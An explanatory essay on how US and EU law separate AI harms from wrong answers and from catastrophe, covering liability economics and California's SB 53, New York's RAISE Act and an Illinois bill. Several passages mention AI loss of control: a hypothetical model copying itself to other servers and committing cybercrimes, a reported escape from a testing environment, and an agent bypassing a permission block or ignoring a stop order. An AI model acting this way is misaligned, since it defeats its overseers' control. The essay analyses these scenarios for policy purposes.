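# AI harms from wrong answers and AI harms from catastrophe: how regulation separates them

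## Two kinds of AI harm and two kinds of legal response

Artificial intelligence can harm people through a wrong answer or through a catastrophe, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union treat the two differently. *Consumer error harm* is loss or injury to a person who relied on, or was described by, a model's false or unsuitable output. *Catastrophic harm* is death or serious injury to many people, or property loss of about a billion dollars or more, to which a model contributed. Most of the models in question are general-purpose programs, like those behind ChatGPT, that write text and computer code and do many other tasks on request. Someone who loses money or is injured because of a wrong answer usually goes to a court or a consumer agency afterwards. California and New York have passed laws on catastrophic harm that require developers of the most powerful models to assess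 the danger and publish their precautions before anything goes wrong.

According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a survey of how researchers and regulators define an "AI incident", the definition affects what people monitor, report and investigate, and increasingly determines who has which obligations and who is liable.

### Five events

The difference is easiest to see in examples. These five are invented.

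1. The refund error. A shop's chatbot tells a customer that she can return a sofa within ninety days. The real limit is thirty, and she loses 800 dollars.
2. The single overdose. A man asks a model how much of his heart medicine he may take. The answer is ten times too high, and he dies.
3. The sixty overdoses. The same model gives the same wrong dose to many users over several months. Sixty of them die, each in a different home.
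4. The deleted data. A company tells an AI coding agent (a model that can run commands by itself) to tidy up its storage. The agent misreads the instruction and wipes the company's records along with the backups. The loss comes to two billion dollars.
5. The pathogen release. A man with a little laboratory training gets expert help from a model, all of it correct, and releases a pathogen that kills 200 strangers.

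| Event | Did the model do what its user wanted? | Victims | Can money undo the harm? | One fault behind many errors? | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund error | No | The user | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Single overdose | No | The user | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Sixty overdoses | No | Users | No | Yes | A large one could |
| Deleted data | No | The user, a company | Mostly | No, one error | A large one could |
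| Pathogen release | Yes | Strangers | No | No error at all | A large one could |

The refund error and the pathogen release differ in nearly every column, so they look like separate subjects. The three events in the rows between them share some features with each, and most arguments about where to draw the line are about events like these.

### Failure, success and the effect of better models

The model succeeded at its task only in the pathogen release. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat this as a basic distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They group dangers by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because the remedies differ. In *misuse* the user intends the harm, while in a *mistake* nobody does. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that has no information that a line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes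 a blackout. Mistakes call for ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, and one remedy they name is a more capable model.

They also expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse, which is why they leave mistakes out of their plan. But by "severe" they mean harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole, and two billion dollars is far below that, so their expectation is less reassuring about the deleted data than it sounds.

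Greater capability does not prevent misuse, and can make it worse. Suppose that a dangerous project takes twenty steps, that one bad instruction ruins it, and that the person attempting it cannot recognise a bad instruction. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all twenty right about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the figure is about 82%. The same improvement on medical questions would remove nine in ten wrong doses. These figures are only illustrative, since real projects are less fragile and people try again when something fails, but the same gain in accuracy does reduce harm from wrong answers while making misuse more likely to succeed.

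The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software: systems that write working code also help people create malware. It reports that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Better accuracy can increase harm from misuse, but it does not if safeguards make the model reliably refuse to help the attacker.

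Obedience may have a similar drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI systems with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although other techniques could in principle avoid this. Their argument is a forecast about future systems with general intelligence, but it suggests that a legal rule rewarding developers for accurate and compliant models could work well against overdoses and do nothing about pathogens.

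Loss of control fits neither pattern. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. Shah and colleagues classify it as *misalignment*, in which the system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend (they use "knowingly" very broadly), and they treat the AI as the adversary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which the company explains how it complies with the new laws on advanced AI, has a separate category for it. This inconsistency is understandable, because loss of control resembles both kinds of harm. As with a wrong dose, nobody asked for the harm. But a model has to be highly capable to escape its developer and stay free, so greater capability adds to the danger, as it does with the pathogen.

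### Victims, size and shared causes

People who buy a product have some influence over the seller. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by whether the victim is a customer or a third party, and by whether the harm is small and frequent or large and rare, with "large" meaning more than $100 million. All four combinations occur. A customer suffers a small harm after taking a model's faulty advice, and a third party does when a model reproduces their copyrighted work. A large harm falls on a customer when a coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns, and on third parties when a model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the article argues for compulsory insurance, but the classification is useful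 without that conclusion because it shows that the size of a harm and the type of victim vary independently.

Trout reads the economic literature as showing that lawsuits matter less when the victims are customers, because customers will pay less for a dangerous product or go elsewhere. That pressure weakens when buyers cannot judge how safe the product is. The man who asked about his heart medicine was such a buyer, since he probably would not have needed to ask if he had been able to check the answer.

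Strangers have no such hold. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 AI incidents recorded since 2016, and cite earlier research which found that the people harmed are often not the system's users. They then compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risk warnings the companies involved had given investors. The warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks on the system), but for only 2% of harms to such things as the supply of news or the democratic process. The study shows which harms companies expect to cost them money, but not that they take less care over harms to outsiders, because a warning to investors isn't a precaution. The two kinds of harm also leave much out. In one of the incidents, in November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news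 outlets by 60–80%, although nobody relied on a false answer or died.

Legislators mostly define catastrophe by the size of the harm, which can be counted, but the thresholds vary widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own plan for dangerous capabilities, counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the five events would meet that threshold. The governance framework that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law includes risks of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of loss from a single incident. The company's higher financial threshold is therefore more than a hundred times its lower one.

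A harm's reversibility is separate from its size. Irreversibility is a good reason to act early, but it does not separate the two kinds of harm. The preparedness plan makes it part of one of five tests for the risks that OpenAI tracks most closely, which requires that the harm either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. Eight hundred dollars would reverse the sofa buyer's loss, and a surviving backup would have reduced the two-billion-dollar loss from the deleted data to a brief disruption. But the single overdose is as irreversible as any of the 200 deaths from the pathogen, and no legislature treats it as a catastrophe.

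The sixty overdoses raise a problem that human error seldom does. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose endangers her own customers, but a model with the same error may repeat it to everyone who asks until somebody notices the pattern. Each household experiences a private misfortune, though from the developer's side the error is closer to a contaminated batch of medicine. One of the main disputes about the line between the two kinds of harm is whether the law should count sixty such deaths as one event.

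People often call a harm like this "systemic", a word with at least three meanings. In ordinary speech, a systemic problem belongs to a whole system rather than one part of it. In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the system, as when a bank's collapse causes its lenders to fail. In the EU's AI Act, it is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the word for the effects of widespread use, such as job losses, and warn that the Act uses it differently. In its governance framework, OpenAI applies it to both the European category and what Californian law calls catastrophic risk. The sixty overdoses are systemic in the ordinary sense and the pathogen release is not, but the pathogen release fits the European definition more clearly.

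### Paying afterwards and acting beforehand

*Liability* is the duty to pay for harm after it has occurred, and the victim enforces it with a lawsuit. An *advance duty* applies before any harm occurs. It may require a developer to test a model, publish a safety framework or submit to an audit, and the state can penalise a developer who neglects it even if nobody has been harmed. Liability also encourages prevention, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

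The standard account of when to use liability and when to use regulation comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell identifies four considerations: whether the private party or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm in full, whether that party might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident between private parties, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation.

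The five events fit this scheme only in part. The shop knows its own refund rule better than any agency does and can easily afford 800 dollars, so liability seems right, although few people will sue over that amount. After the pathogen release, investigators may never learn which model helped, and a small developer could not compensate 200 families. Both problems favour advance duties. But the developer probably knows far more about its model than a government office does, which favours liability for catastrophes too.

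Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies parties, whether individuals or firms, that cannot pay all they legally owe. Suppose a developer has assets of one billion dollars and an accident would do ten billion dollars of damage. A safety test costing five million would lower the chance of the accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The test is worth ten million dollars to society (1/1,000 of ten billion), twice what it costs. But the developer can lose no more than its one billion, so the test is worth only one million to the developer, which will skip it if it considers only its own finances.

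Trout points out that for companies with considerable assets, inability to pay matters only when the catastrophe is large. If courts awarded ten million dollars for each death (a round number assumed for illustration), the sixty overdoses would cost 600 million dollars and the pathogen release two billion, the same as the deleted data. The biggest AI companies could probably pay any of these bills, but one might bankrupt a developer with annual revenue of 500 million dollars, the size at which the Californian and New York laws impose their main duties. Inability to pay is therefore a decent argument for imposing advance duties on smaller developers at a harm threshold of a billion dollars. For the biggest companies, the argument becomes strong only at a much higher level of harm, nearer to the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's plan.

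A legislature need not choose one tool for each kind of harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that both tools fall short when used alone, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk, and the chance of escaping suit or full payment weakens the incentive that liability creates. Using them together is generally better. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about AI: even sophisticated rules made in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, so the law also needs ways to respond afterwards. Reserving advance duties for catastrophe and leaving wrong answers to the courts is a policy choice that needs its own justification.

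### Three jobs for one line

A *severity threshold* is the number of casualties or the amount of money at which a legal category begins to apply. Legislators have proposed such thresholds for three purposes.

One legal response is to impose duties on developers before any harm occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", which the law firm Goodwin summarises as a danger of mass casualties or a billion dollars of property damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. The state's attorney general will enforce it. Injured people cannot sue under it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

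A legal category for catastrophic harm can also limit lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), a proposed bill, would define "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that developers of the most advanced models would not be liable for such harm if they had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, was backing an opposing bill.

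The distinction between the two kinds of harm can also divide power between governments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of its sponsors. States would keep their authority over consumer protection, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. They could therefore still act on the refund error, while the federal government would handle the pathogen release.

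Raising a threshold from 50 casualties to 100 has different effects depending on what the threshold does. If it triggers duties, developers have fewer dangers to prepare for. If it limits lawsuits, it protects developers in fewer disasters, and the victims of one that injures 70 people can sue again. If it divides power between the federal government and the states, the states can regulate more. The Illinois bill also reverses the usual order by shielding developers from lawsuits over the larger harm. The widow of the man who took the single overdose could sue the developer under ordinary law, but the families of the 200 people killed by the pathogen could not, so long as the developer had published its reports and had not acted recklessly or with intent.

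## The case for advance duties aimed only at catastrophe

One view is that advance duties should apply only to catastrophic harm, with wrong answers left to the courts, consumer agencies and the market. California's SB 53 is the law closest to this view. Its author, the experts whose report shaped it and a developer that endorsed it have all given reasons for this approach, and sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act have since given similar ones.

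### The supporters' reasons

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, who wrote SB 53, recalls dinners at which people from the AI industry worried that everyone was relying on "non-binding pledges" from the companies (*Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, a podcast interview; Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). His first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their models and exposed them to liability if they didn't and something went wrong. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener says that approach "didn't fly", so SB 53 mostly requires developers to be open about what they do. According to a press release from his office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, the bill writes the companies' voluntary commitments into law so that they all compete on the same terms, and it creates no new liability for harm.

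After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), gives the fullest reasoning for acting early, though it backs no particular bill. It argues that if the analysts who foresee the most extreme risks are right, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious, but the working group says it is unsure whether they are right. People also cannot opt out of AI's effects on a whole society, whereas they can protect themselves from some other dangers by wearing a seat belt or not smoking.

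The working group's other reason is that early mistakes are hard to undo. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted him, but the security flaws remained and became harder to fix as the network grew. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that litigation is "reactive and piecemeal" and that legislators should not let it become the default. The example is limited evidence for this because it was a criminal prosecution of the man who released the program. It shows little about what would have happened if victims had been able to sue the makers of insecure software, which is closer to suing an AI developer.

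Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that without the law, companies building ever more powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. The company had been less supportive of the earlier bill, SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that SB 1047's precise tests would have been too rigid and soon out of date. If that bill did become law, Anthropic wanted the government "to maintain a laser focus on catastrophic risks", as THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports.

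The FRONTIER Act's sponsors base their case on both the danger and the small number of companies involved. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from the office of Representative Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin says that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and spares startups. Representative Erin Houchin cites an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, and says that incidents like this shouldn't be kept secret. Her example supports advance duties because an escape that injures nobody leaves no victim to sue, and the public may never find out about it unless the developer has a duty to report it.

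Few of these people hold that advance duties should cover only catastrophe. Wiener also worries about discrimination by algorithms, lost jobs and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves. The working group favours some duties that depend on how widely people use a model. Anthropic's plea for a "laser focus" was about how officials should apply one bill. They all support a separate law on catastrophe, but the stricter claim that advance duties should stop there needs more argument than they give it.

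### When regulation does better than lawsuits

Part of that argument comes from economics. Shavell's four considerations favor regulation over liability when the harm could exceed everything the injurer owns, when the injurer might escape suit, when a public authority knows more about the risk than the injurer does, and when regulation is cheaper to run.

A numerical example illustrates the first condition. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing 100 billion dollars of harm, and a precaution costing 30 million dollars would cut that chance to 1 in 2,000. The precaution removes a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing 100 billion dollars, so it is worth 50 million dollars to society, more than it costs. But a developer with 10 billion dollars in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only 5 million dollars to the developer, and the fear of lawsuits alone will not make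 it pay for the precaution.

The table varies the developer's wealth and its chance of having to pay.

| Who is deciding | Largest possible loss | Chance of having to pay if harm occurs | Value of the precaution | Worth 30 million dollars? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $100 billion | Certain | $50 million | Yes |
| Developer with $10 billion | $10 billion | Certain | $5 million | No |
| Developer with $60 billion | $60 billion | Certain | $30 million | Just |
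| Developer with $100 billion or more | $100 billion | Certain | $50 million | Yes |
| The same developer, harder to sue | $100 billion | One in two | $25 million | No |

Liability alone is enough to make a developer worth more than 60 billion dollars take the precaution, provided that its victims can prove their case. Google and Meta are worth far more than that, so proof matters more for them. If the victims of a pathogen release could prove only half the time that a developer's model had made a difference, even the richest developer would skip the precaution.

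The size of the harm matters just as much. For a harm of a billion dollars, the threshold for catastrophe in the US laws, the same precaution would be worth only 500,000 dollars to society, far less than its cost of 30 million. The example therefore supports strong duties against harms far above the legal threshold. A supporter can reply that the threshold is only a minimum, and that a developer that prepares for billion-dollar accidents also prepares for the much larger ones that make up most of the expected loss. That seems right for pathogens, where the same safeguards would work against an attack of any size, but it is less obvious for a coding agent that deletes data.

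The same arithmetic can roughly test the working group's appeal to the stakes. Suppose the analysts behind the 1-in-1,000 estimate may be wrong, and that the danger is negligible if they are. The precaution is then worth its cost to society only if they have at least a 60% chance of being right. If the harm would be a trillion dollars, a 6% chance is enough. High stakes are therefore a real argument for the precaution, but how much spending they justify depends on figures that nobody has agreed on.

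### Who knows more, and what disclosure can do about it

Shavell's third condition counts against the view. Bommasani and colleagues say that frontier developers know the most about what their models can do and how dangerous they are. A regulator that knows less may demand the wrong precautions.

Supporters answer that under SB 53 each large developer writes its own safety plan, so the state does not have to know better. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing a July draft, noted that the bill set no particular standard for these plans. Developers had to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risk. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey similarly argues for starting with disclosure because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

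This is a good answer to the problem of knowledge, but it weakens the argument from inability to pay. Inability to pay is a reason the state might force a developer to spend the 30 million dollars, and a duty to publish a plan does not force it to spend anything on the precaution. Wiener accepts this, telling Frazier and colleagues that SB 53 is "not mandating what they have to do". A company with no safety policy would have to admit it and face the blowback, which he expects few to risk.

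Embarrassment would change a developer's behavior only if it were expensive enough. In the example, the developer with 10 billion dollars gains 5 million from the precaution and pays 30 million, so it will take the precaution only if disclosing its absence would cost at least another 25 million in lost customers, investors or staff. That is 5% of a year's sales for a company with 500 million dollars in annual revenue. A frontier developer with no plan to prevent its models from helping people make biological weapons could quite possibly lose that much. A developer with a plausible but mediocre plan is less likely to, since most customers couldn't tell it from a good one.

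Disclosure has the advantage of being cheaper than the 30-million-dollar precaution. The working group points out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use. It recommends independent checks, under the slogan "trust but verify", to make the information more useful. It cites evidence from the tobacco and oil industries that companies with damaging research may publish something more comforting.

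### Do wrong answers correct themselves?

The best reason to leave wrong answers out of advance duties is that they get corrected without such duties, or at least much more readily than catastrophes do. They happen often and people can see them. A customer who loses money can sue or go elsewhere, and the business that deploys a model knows the setting better than either the developer or the state. A shop, for instance, can check its chatbot's answers against its own refund policy.

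The strongest part of this argument is that catastrophes are too rare for a developer's record to show how safe it is. If two models each answer 10,000 medical questions, one with an error rate of 1% and the other with a rate of 0.5%, the first will make about 100 mistakes and the second about 50, and anyone who checks the answers will see which is better. But if one developer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1-in-2,000 chance, the first has a 99.0% chance of causing none in ten years and the second has a 99.5% chance. Customers, insurers and courts cannot tell the two developers apart by experience. If society wants the safer developer's precautions, it has to require them before any accident happens.

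But people can learn from an error only if somebody notices it. The customer with the sofa finds out when the shop refuses her refund. The man who takes too much heart medicine may die of what looks like heart disease, and his family may never connect his death with a conversation on his phone. A hundred wrong doses in a hundred different households provide very little evidence unless one person sees them all. Bommasani and colleagues add that people may not know a model powers the application they are using. They also cite evidence of poor reporting in medicine, where compliance can be low even when the law requires people to report harmful reactions to vaccines.

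Cigarettes are an awkward precedent for self-correction, because they harmed enormous numbers of paying customers in a country with many lawyers, yet correction took decades. As the working group recounts, strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, the first warning labels came in 1966, and the four largest American manufacturers did not settle with the states until 1998. The settlement cost them an estimated 200 to 240 billion dollars over its first 25 years, but it came only after decades of illness. The manufacturers had hidden what they knew, cancer takes years to develop, and smokers found it hard to quit. Most wrong answers do their damage faster and more openly. The comparison suggests that self-correction depends on how soon a harm appears and how easily people can trace it, and that even a common harm can be hard to trace.

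Small claims raise a different problem, which is that many victims may never sue. Suppose the shop's chatbot misleads 10,000 customers, who lose 800 dollars each, or 8 million in total. Fixing the chatbot would cost 500,000. If only one customer in a hundred pursues a claim and wins, the shop pays 80,000 dollars, so the claims alone give it no financial reason to make the repair. The repair would save the shop money only if more than 6% of customers succeeded. These figures are invented, but an 800-dollar claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time, and many people would rather give up than spend a day in small-claims court. Shavell's second condition, that the injurer may escape suit, can therefore apply to very small harms as well as very large ones. Departing customers, consumer agencies and lawsuits that combine many claims also put pressure on the shop. Still, each victim's right to sue doesn't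 guarantee that a harm is under control.

The claim that businesses know their setting holds for the shop but not for the man with the heart medicine, who asked a general-purpose model directly, with no business between him and the developer. Even when a business is involved, such as a hospital that builds a tool on somebody else's model, it can test the doses the tool recommends but may be unable to repair the underlying fault.

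The supporters have two decent replies. The first is that the comparison with catastrophe still favours them, because catching errors slowly can still be much better than being unable to catch them at all. The sixty overdoses happen over several months, so somebody may notice the pattern and the developer can correct the model in time to protect some of the later victims. The 200 people killed by the pathogen have no such chance, because a single release is enough to kill them all.

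The second reply is that a law on catastrophe need not be the only law. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 told Wiener to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave the models alone. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), he answers that the two approaches are "not mutually exclusive", and complains that some of the same people also oppose rules on harmful uses. He adds that people can already sue developers under existing law that is far broader than his bill. The working group likewise thinks that existing agencies could deal with many harms once they hear about them. This is a sensible defence of SB 53, but it gives up part of the original claim. If other laws should also require precautions against wrong answers, then advance duties should cover more than catastrophe, and the legislature has only divided them between statutes.

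### Sparing everyone else

The remaining argument is about cost and corresponds to Shavell's fourth condition. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, while running a regulator and complying with its rules cost money every year. An advance duty on every business with a chatbot would be expensive even if most of them never hurt anyone.

The Californian bills avoided this by covering very few companies. SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in a later analysis, called SB 53, which has a revenue threshold of $500 million, "very light-touch". Amodei told KQED that Anthropic liked the distinction between large and small companies because it didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

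Sparing small companies, however, is a reason to limit who has duties, and does not by itself show which harms those duties should cover. A legislature could require the same few developers to test for wrong medical doses and report the results, while still exempting every shop with a chatbot. The extra cost would fall on companies that can afford it, some of which run such tests anyway.

A better argument for a narrow list of harms is that regulators have limited attention. The working group warns that some reporting systems in other fields have required too much, which buried important reports among trivial ones. It therefore recommends starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and revising it as evidence comes in. Handling reports is also expensive. The group cites an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports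 of cyber incidents, although it thinks the benefits probably far exceed that. Both points support starting with catastrophe. Whether the list should later expand would depend on what the reports showed, and wrong doses that kill people would be a strong candidate for the second version.

The exemption for small companies also conflicts with the argument from inability to pay, because small developers are the least able to compensate their victims. Anthropic regards the exemption as relief from unnecessary burdens, and when it endorsed the bill it argued that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models. Bommasani and colleagues, however, caution against thresholds based on a company's general size, because small organisations, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Under the July draft of SB 53, the attorney general had to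 alert the legislature if less wealthy developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but the main duties would not apply to those developers until legislators passed a new law.

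## How California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk

The definition of *catastrophic risk* in California's SB 53 determines whether the law separates catastrophes from wrong answers. New York and Illinois have copied the definition almost word for word, so it now sets the scope of all three laws.

The enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, has five elements. There must be a foreseeable and material risk. A developer's work on a frontier model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage to property. It must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

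1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The first four elements fit a large disaster of almost any kind. The three pathways are what keep most mistakes out.

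### What each element requires

Because the definition describes a risk rather than a harm, the duties can apply before anyone gets hurt. Lawyers usually take "foreseeable" to mean that a reasonable person could have anticipated the danger, and "material" to mean big enough to matter. The act doesn't define either word or attach a probability to them. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic is probably material and a 1-in-a-trillion chance probably isn't, but a large developer has to use its own judgement for anything in between. The developer also chooses its own tests for when a model's abilities have become dangerous.

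A model contributes materially if it makes a real difference, even if it is not the main cause. For example, a person who uses a model to help release a pathogen may also have relied on textbooks, a rented laboratory and a friend's advice. The contribution can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage matters because a thief could copy a model that the developer never released.

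The casualty threshold counts deaths and serious injuries equally, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if everyone recovers. Meeting either the casualty or the property threshold is sufficient, but the two kinds of harm are not added together. An attack that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold.

Property can be intangible, which presumably includes a company's data. A fall in the value of shares does not count. If a cyberattack destroyed equipment worth $300 million and the victim's shares then lost $5 billion in value, only the $300 million would count. It is less clear whether lost sales count. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 included damage to "rights in money or property", but the final wording covers only damage to property or its loss.

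The same draft allowed the harm to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final text keeps only the single incident and doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the sixty overdoses would count as a single incident.

Under the definition's pathways, expert help with a weapon counts even when a human directs every step, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who gets expert advice from a model but runs the cyberattack himself therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however much damage he does. The July draft would have included him, because it covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. The vetoed SB 1047 would also have included him if he had attacked critical infrastructure with precise instructions from a model. This may be the largest gap in the definition, and it concerns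 deliberate attacks, the sort of danger the law's supporters usually have in mind.

Under the definition of catastrophic risk, evading control does not have to involve a weapon or a crime. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the evasion must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. In the bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, that condition applies only to one of the incidents that developers must report, not to the definition.

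In *SB 53* (2025), its analysis of the bill's September version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection bases these three pathways on *marginal risk*, the danger that a model adds to what existing technology already makes possible. A search engine can lead someone to research on deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can also put the research together and guide the user through making a pathogen, which used to take an expert. The committee makes a similar argument about cyberattacks and adds that models able to act with little prompting could commit crimes or escape control in ways that older technology could not.

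Marginal risk is also a fair reason to exclude ordinary mistakes, since people accidentally deleted their employers' records long before AI. But the same test could justify including some mistakes. A human administrator usually works for one company at a time, while copies of one coding agent may work for thousands, so a fault they all share would be a new danger in the committee's sense.

Four exclusions narrow the definition further. Besides the fall in share values, the law leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and harm done by a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm. The fourth exclusion covers information the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (the general-purpose model behind most chatbots). A developer therefore can't defend its model by showing that a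 rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. The exclusion would cover a recipe printed in a textbook, but probably not one the model assembled from forty scattered papers, because a novice would find the papers useful only once they were combined.

### The five events under the definition

The definition applies to risks rather than past events, so the table shows whether a foreseeable risk of each event would qualify, assuming a frontier model was involved.

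| Event | Large enough? | Single incident? | One of the three pathways? | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund error | No | Yes | No | No |
| Single overdose | No | Yes | No | No |
| Sixty overdoses | Yes, 60 deaths | Doubtful | No | No |
| Deleted data | Yes, if the loss is a loss of property | Yes | No, on its face | No |
| Pathogen release | Yes, 200 deaths | Yes | Yes, expert help with a biological weapon | Yes |

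The deleted data is the best test of whether the size of a loss is enough on its own, because the loss is twice the threshold and comes from one event. A prosecutor would still have to fit it into one of the act's pathways. The agent gave nobody a weapon, and it committed no theft because it took nothing. The act does not define a cyberattack, but the word suggests an attack, and the agent was trying to follow its user's instruction to tidy up. It misread that instruction, which is different from escaping the user's control.

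A court would probably leave the accident out of the act's definition of catastrophic risk, because "evading" suggests more than a misunderstanding. The argument for including it is that the agent did something its user never wanted and couldn't stop in time, which is a loss of control in the everyday sense. The act's opening findings also name "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the examples that follow are hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

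The result could have been different if the agent had bypassed a permission block or kept deleting after its user told it to stop, since either could plausibly count as evading control. The company would have lost the same records and two billion dollars, but a foreseeable risk of that event would now count as catastrophic. If a human criminal had ordered the agent to delete everything, the event would again fall outside the definition, because a person would have been supervising the attack.

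The overdoses would not meet these definitions however many people died, because a wrong dose doesn't involve a weapon, a crime committed without human supervision or a model escaping control. Shah and colleagues' power-grid blackout wouldn't meet them either, even if it killed a thousand people.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), could have covered more accidents than SB 53. The final bill covered unsupervised conduct by an AI model that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it. Some grossly negligent killings are crimes, so the bill could have covered some fatal mistakes. It also had a catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. SB 53 replaced the catch-all with a closed list. Developers can more easily tell what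 the law covers, but it doesn't cover kinds of disaster that the drafters didn't think of.

### Where the numbers came from

The billion-dollar threshold began as 500 million dollars in SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version of the bill used that figure for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for autonomous conduct that would be criminal. The final bill kept the figure, adjusted annually for inflation, and referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number. The bill's findings don't explain the choice of 500 million. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, called such harms "extraordinary", but that description doesn't explain why the threshold was 500 million rather than 300 million or 800 million.

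Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it didn't account for how and where people used a model. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, doubled the damage threshold and set a specific number of casualties. Its July 2025 draft defined a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. By September, the casualty threshold had dropped to 50. The Assembly committee listed many changes that had narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, but this change widened it, and the committee gave no reason for it. The act's findings don't explain either threshold.

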